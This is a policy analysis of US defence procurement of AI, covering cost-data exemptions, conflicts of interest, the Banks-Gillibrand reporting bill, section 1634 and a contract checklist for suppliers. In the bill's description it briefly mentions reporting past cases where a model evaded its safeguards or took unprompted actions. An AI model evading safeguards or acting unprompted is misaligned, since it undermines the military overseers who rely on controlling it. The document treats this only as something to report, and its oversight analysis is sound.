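In 2025 Congress was considering a defence bill that would reduce cost disclosure. In the Lawfare article *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill warned that the bill would weaken the DoD's ability to negotiate reasonable prices and check contractors' claims. Gledhill also criticised proposed cuts to testing requirements. The concern is that, with less disclosure and testing, the DoD would know less about what it was buying just as its spending on AI was growing quickly. The Army had recently announced plans to buy up to $10 billion of software from Palantir.

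The final act raised the threshold for certified cost data and exempted most sales by non-traditional contractors. Gledhill's warning was a prediction, and no public data yet show that the change has made military AI more expensive. The exemption probably does little harm when two startups compete for a first prototype, and it attracts firms that would otherwise refuse to bid. But it is much harder to defend for a $300 million follow-on order to a company that no longer has a competitor.

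Cost data are also less useful for software than for missiles. Suppliers incur most of the cost of an AI platform while developing it, and adding another user may cost them very little, so an auditor cannot just add a normal profit to the cost of each copy. It often helps more to know what other customers pay, how many users they have, and how fast the price has risen. Poland's $300 million is a useful public benchmark, but no one can calculate a price per user unless the ministry discloses the number of users.

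Congress may restore some disclosure. The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), had sections on reporting other transaction agreements and price increases, and on companies that submit cost data late.

### Officials and investors with a stake

Two sources told Vincent that the Business Operators for National Defense (BOND) programme had influenced Feinberg's memo. The DoD launched BOND in February 2026 to place business executives in its procurement process, where they suggest ways to speed up weapons production. People who have run factories may spot delays that officials miss, but they may also favour companies they know, own shares in or hope to work for. The Army's reservists from technology firms raise the same problem. The Senate committee's bill would require quarterly briefings on BOND.

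Officials also move to and from suppliers. Vincent cites Greg Barbaccia, the federal government's outgoing chief information officer, who was due to return to Palantir, as an example of the company's personnel ties to the administration. Overseers need to know about such moves, because an official who expects a job with a supplier has a reason to avoid a dispute over a missed test. The moves are legal within limits and do not prove that anyone made a biased decision. The Senate committee's bill had a section on restricting the later employment of certain senior officers and officials.

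Investors can have a different kind of conflict. In September 2026 the DoD signed an other transaction agreement worth up to $100 million in its first year with Red Cell Partners, which founds and funds technology companies. Mark Esper, a former defense secretary, is a partner at the firm and chairs its national security practice. *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Red Cell will be the prime contractor and its own companies will do the work. A prime contractor normally has a reason to replace a subcontractor that performs badly, but Red Cell would reduce the value of its own investment by doing so.

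The agreement does protect the DoD in one important way, because Red Cell bears the initial costs and its companies earn money only if they save the department money. But the payment depends on how the savings are calculated. Suppose an AI auditing tool lets the Air Force cancel a $20 million consulting contract, and the supplier keeps 20 percent of the savings, or $4 million. If the Air Force then spends $8 million on staff to check the tool's work, it has saved only $12 million, and the supplier should get $2.4 million. An official with no stake in Red Cell should calculate the savings, using rules that both sides agreed in advance.

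### "Buying Blind" and the record of ordinary contracts

Tillipman connects several of these problems in an article called *Buying Blind*, about corruption risk and weak oversight in government purchases of AI. Its central argument is that the fastest ways to buy AI are also the ones that make it hardest for the government to negotiate protections for itself. Tillipman summarises it in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

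Commercial purchasing rules limit the government's ability to demand terms that other customers do not get. An agency may receive an AI feature as an upgrade to office software it already uses, and would have to renegotiate the whole software agreement to add an audit right or a ban on unannounced changes. Agencies that order through a government-wide catalogue inherit terms that somebody else negotiated. A slower form of negotiated contract leaves more room for special terms, but officials in a hurry tend to avoid it.

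*Buying Blind* explains persuasively how protections disappear, but ordinary contracts have also left the military dependent on its suppliers. The DoD bought the F-35 under standard contracts. About 30 years after the programme took shape, the U.S. House's negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027 still includes a section on implementing GAO's recommendations about the technical data needed to maintain the aircraft. The F-35 upgrade and the GPS control system also ran years late despite audit rights. Toh and Mullins agree that the problem is older than AI and blame decades of outsourcing, during which the defence industry merged into a few dominant companies and the promised savings mostly failed to appear.

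Supporters of commercial buying can also argue that competition holds suppliers to account. A supplier that expects to lose its next order has a strong reason to fix faults, even without an audit. An army can test a rival's product in a week and threaten to switch, while an audit may take a year. The Army chose Anduril's data layer over Lockheed Martin's after trying both, and Project Maven survived Google's departure because other companies took over.

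This argument is good when the army has a real alternative and enough information to use it. An army without logs may not know which of two suppliers caused a failure, and an army that would have to pay $100 million to switch suppliers cannot credibly threaten to leave. The power to drop a supplier can also discourage honest negotiation. Tillipman warns that after the government's treatment of Anthropic, companies may accept whatever terms officials propose, including terms that protect neither side well. Competition can replace some price disclosure, because rival bids reveal much of the same information, but it cannot replace records of what the software did.

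### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed requiring the largest AI contractors to report regularly to the DoD. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies that have AI deals worth at least $100 million with the department and meet some further conditions. Banks told Vincent that the aim was to stop insider threats, while Gillibrand stressed the lack of safeguards on powerful AI.

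The companies would have to disclose how they protect their models and who can access the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They would also report past cases where a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions. The DoD would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations.

The Senate committee had already put a very similar measure in section 1634 of its defence bill in June, but with one important difference in the deadlines.

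| | Banks-Gillibrand bill | Section 1634 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies with at least $100 million in AI deals, with further conditions | Companies with or seeking at least $100 million in AI contracts, if they spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that did |
| Within 72 hours | The company reports national security incidents, such as stolen weights | The company reports any acute national security risk |
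| Within seven days | The company reports serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour | The DoD notifies Congress of what the company reported |
| Every 90 days | The company certifies that its information is still accurate | The same |

The $100 million threshold protects small firms from costs they could not bear. If the filings need five specialists at $200,000 a year each, they cost $1 million a year. That is 1 percent of a one-year contract worth $100 million, but 20 percent of one worth $5 million, the average size of a DIU prototype award.

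Any threshold also leaves gaps. The Army's first command network contract with Anduril's team was worth $99.6 million, so a company with no other AI contract would have fallen $400,000 short of the threshold and escaped the duty. Under section 1634, a startup with a $340 million order for targeting software would be exempt if it had trained its own small model, because it would not have spent $1 billion on research. If it built the same tool on a frontier model, it would have to report.

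Section 1634 sensibly covers long supply chains by requiring an integrator to report on another company's model as well as its own work. But the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the contractor learns of the problem. If a developer discovers a theft on 1 March and tells the integrator on 11 March, the integrator can meet its deadline by telling the DoD on 14 March. A developer with enough DoD contracts of its own would have to report sooner, but the integrator's contract with any developer should set a much shorter deadline for telling the integrator.

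Both measures are mainly about security. A company would clearly have to report a stolen model, but it is less certain that it would have to report that its software mistook a bus for a rocket launcher. Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a House subcommittee's proposal for a separate programme to report and fix AI incidents inside the DoD, with protection for people who disclose them. The programme could cover mistakes that soldiers notice before the company does. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers have written to defence officials, concerned that weak governance may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. A reliable reporting system would give Congress better evidence for investigating such concerns.

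The Banks-Gillibrand bill has not become law. Gillibrand's earlier and broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), also set 72-hour and seven-day deadlines for contractors but attracted no cosponsors, according to PolicyRisk's *S4656*. The defence authorisation act was the more likely route. The House passed its version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee released negotiated text on 8 December. Both chambers published versions that day, and some differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Until the president signs an act containing the reporting duties, officials who want them must write them into contracts.

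The negotiated text includes a section on the availability of the independent test office's annual reports, some of which the DoD has removed from public view.

Some oversight duties are already law. The fiscal 2026 act requires the DoD to assess every major AI system by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The rule covers operational systems with at least 500 users a year, so it should include Maven, but it could miss a more dangerous system that only a few specialists use. The DoD must also tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and explain why. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that officials should also tell Congress when they extend a waiver, because a temporary exception could otherwise last for years.

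### A contract checklist

The last column of the table is a rough judgement for a firm of about 40 people with no compliance department.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to do | Could a small firm afford it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Record each input, output, model version and user, and store the records on government computers | Yes |
| Test data | Hand over results and known failures, and let the military test every version | Yes, if the military pays for the trials |
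| Model changes | Give 30 days' notice and keep the old version running until the military accepts the new one | Yes for its own model; no for a frontier developer's |
| Data and interfaces | Export all data and labels in a documented format, and let rival products connect | Yes |
| Prices | Disclose what other customers pay and give early notice of increases | Yes |
| Certified cost data | Open its books when the military has no other bidder | No |
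| Incident reports | Report security incidents within 72 hours, and dangerous errors and other serious faults within seven days | Yes for the reports; no for round-the-clock monitoring |
| Security certificates | Confirm every 90 days that a full security file is accurate | No |
| Protection of the weights | Defend them against a foreign intelligence service | No |
| Leaving | Help with a move to another supplier for a year at a price fixed in advance | Yes, if the military pays |
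| Conflicts of interest | List investors and former officials with a stake in the contract | Yes |
| Responsibility | Name one manager who answers for failures | Yes |

The military must also promise to name its own responsible official and to replace that person promptly when he or she moves to another post. The fiscal 2026 act groups related programmes into portfolios, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The head of a portfolio can have more power to drop a failing product, but may be responsible for too many systems to notice that one has started to mistake buses for rocket launchers, so each system also needs its own named official.

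If a small firm cannot afford a protection, the military can often provide it. It can keep the weights on its own secure network, monitor that network day and night, and get notice of model changes directly from the frontier developer. It could also require certified cost data only for large orders without a competitor, and pay for the accountants. A fair comparison with a prime contractor's bid should include the cost of these services. A startup's offer may still be cheaper, but it will look cheaper than it is if officials drop the protections that are difficult for a small firm to provide.

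At least a year before the contract ends, the army should also rehearse leaving the supplier. It could export a month of data, connect a rival's model to one function, and have its own staff run that setup for a week. If the export is unusable, the army can require the supplier to fix it as a condition of renewal.
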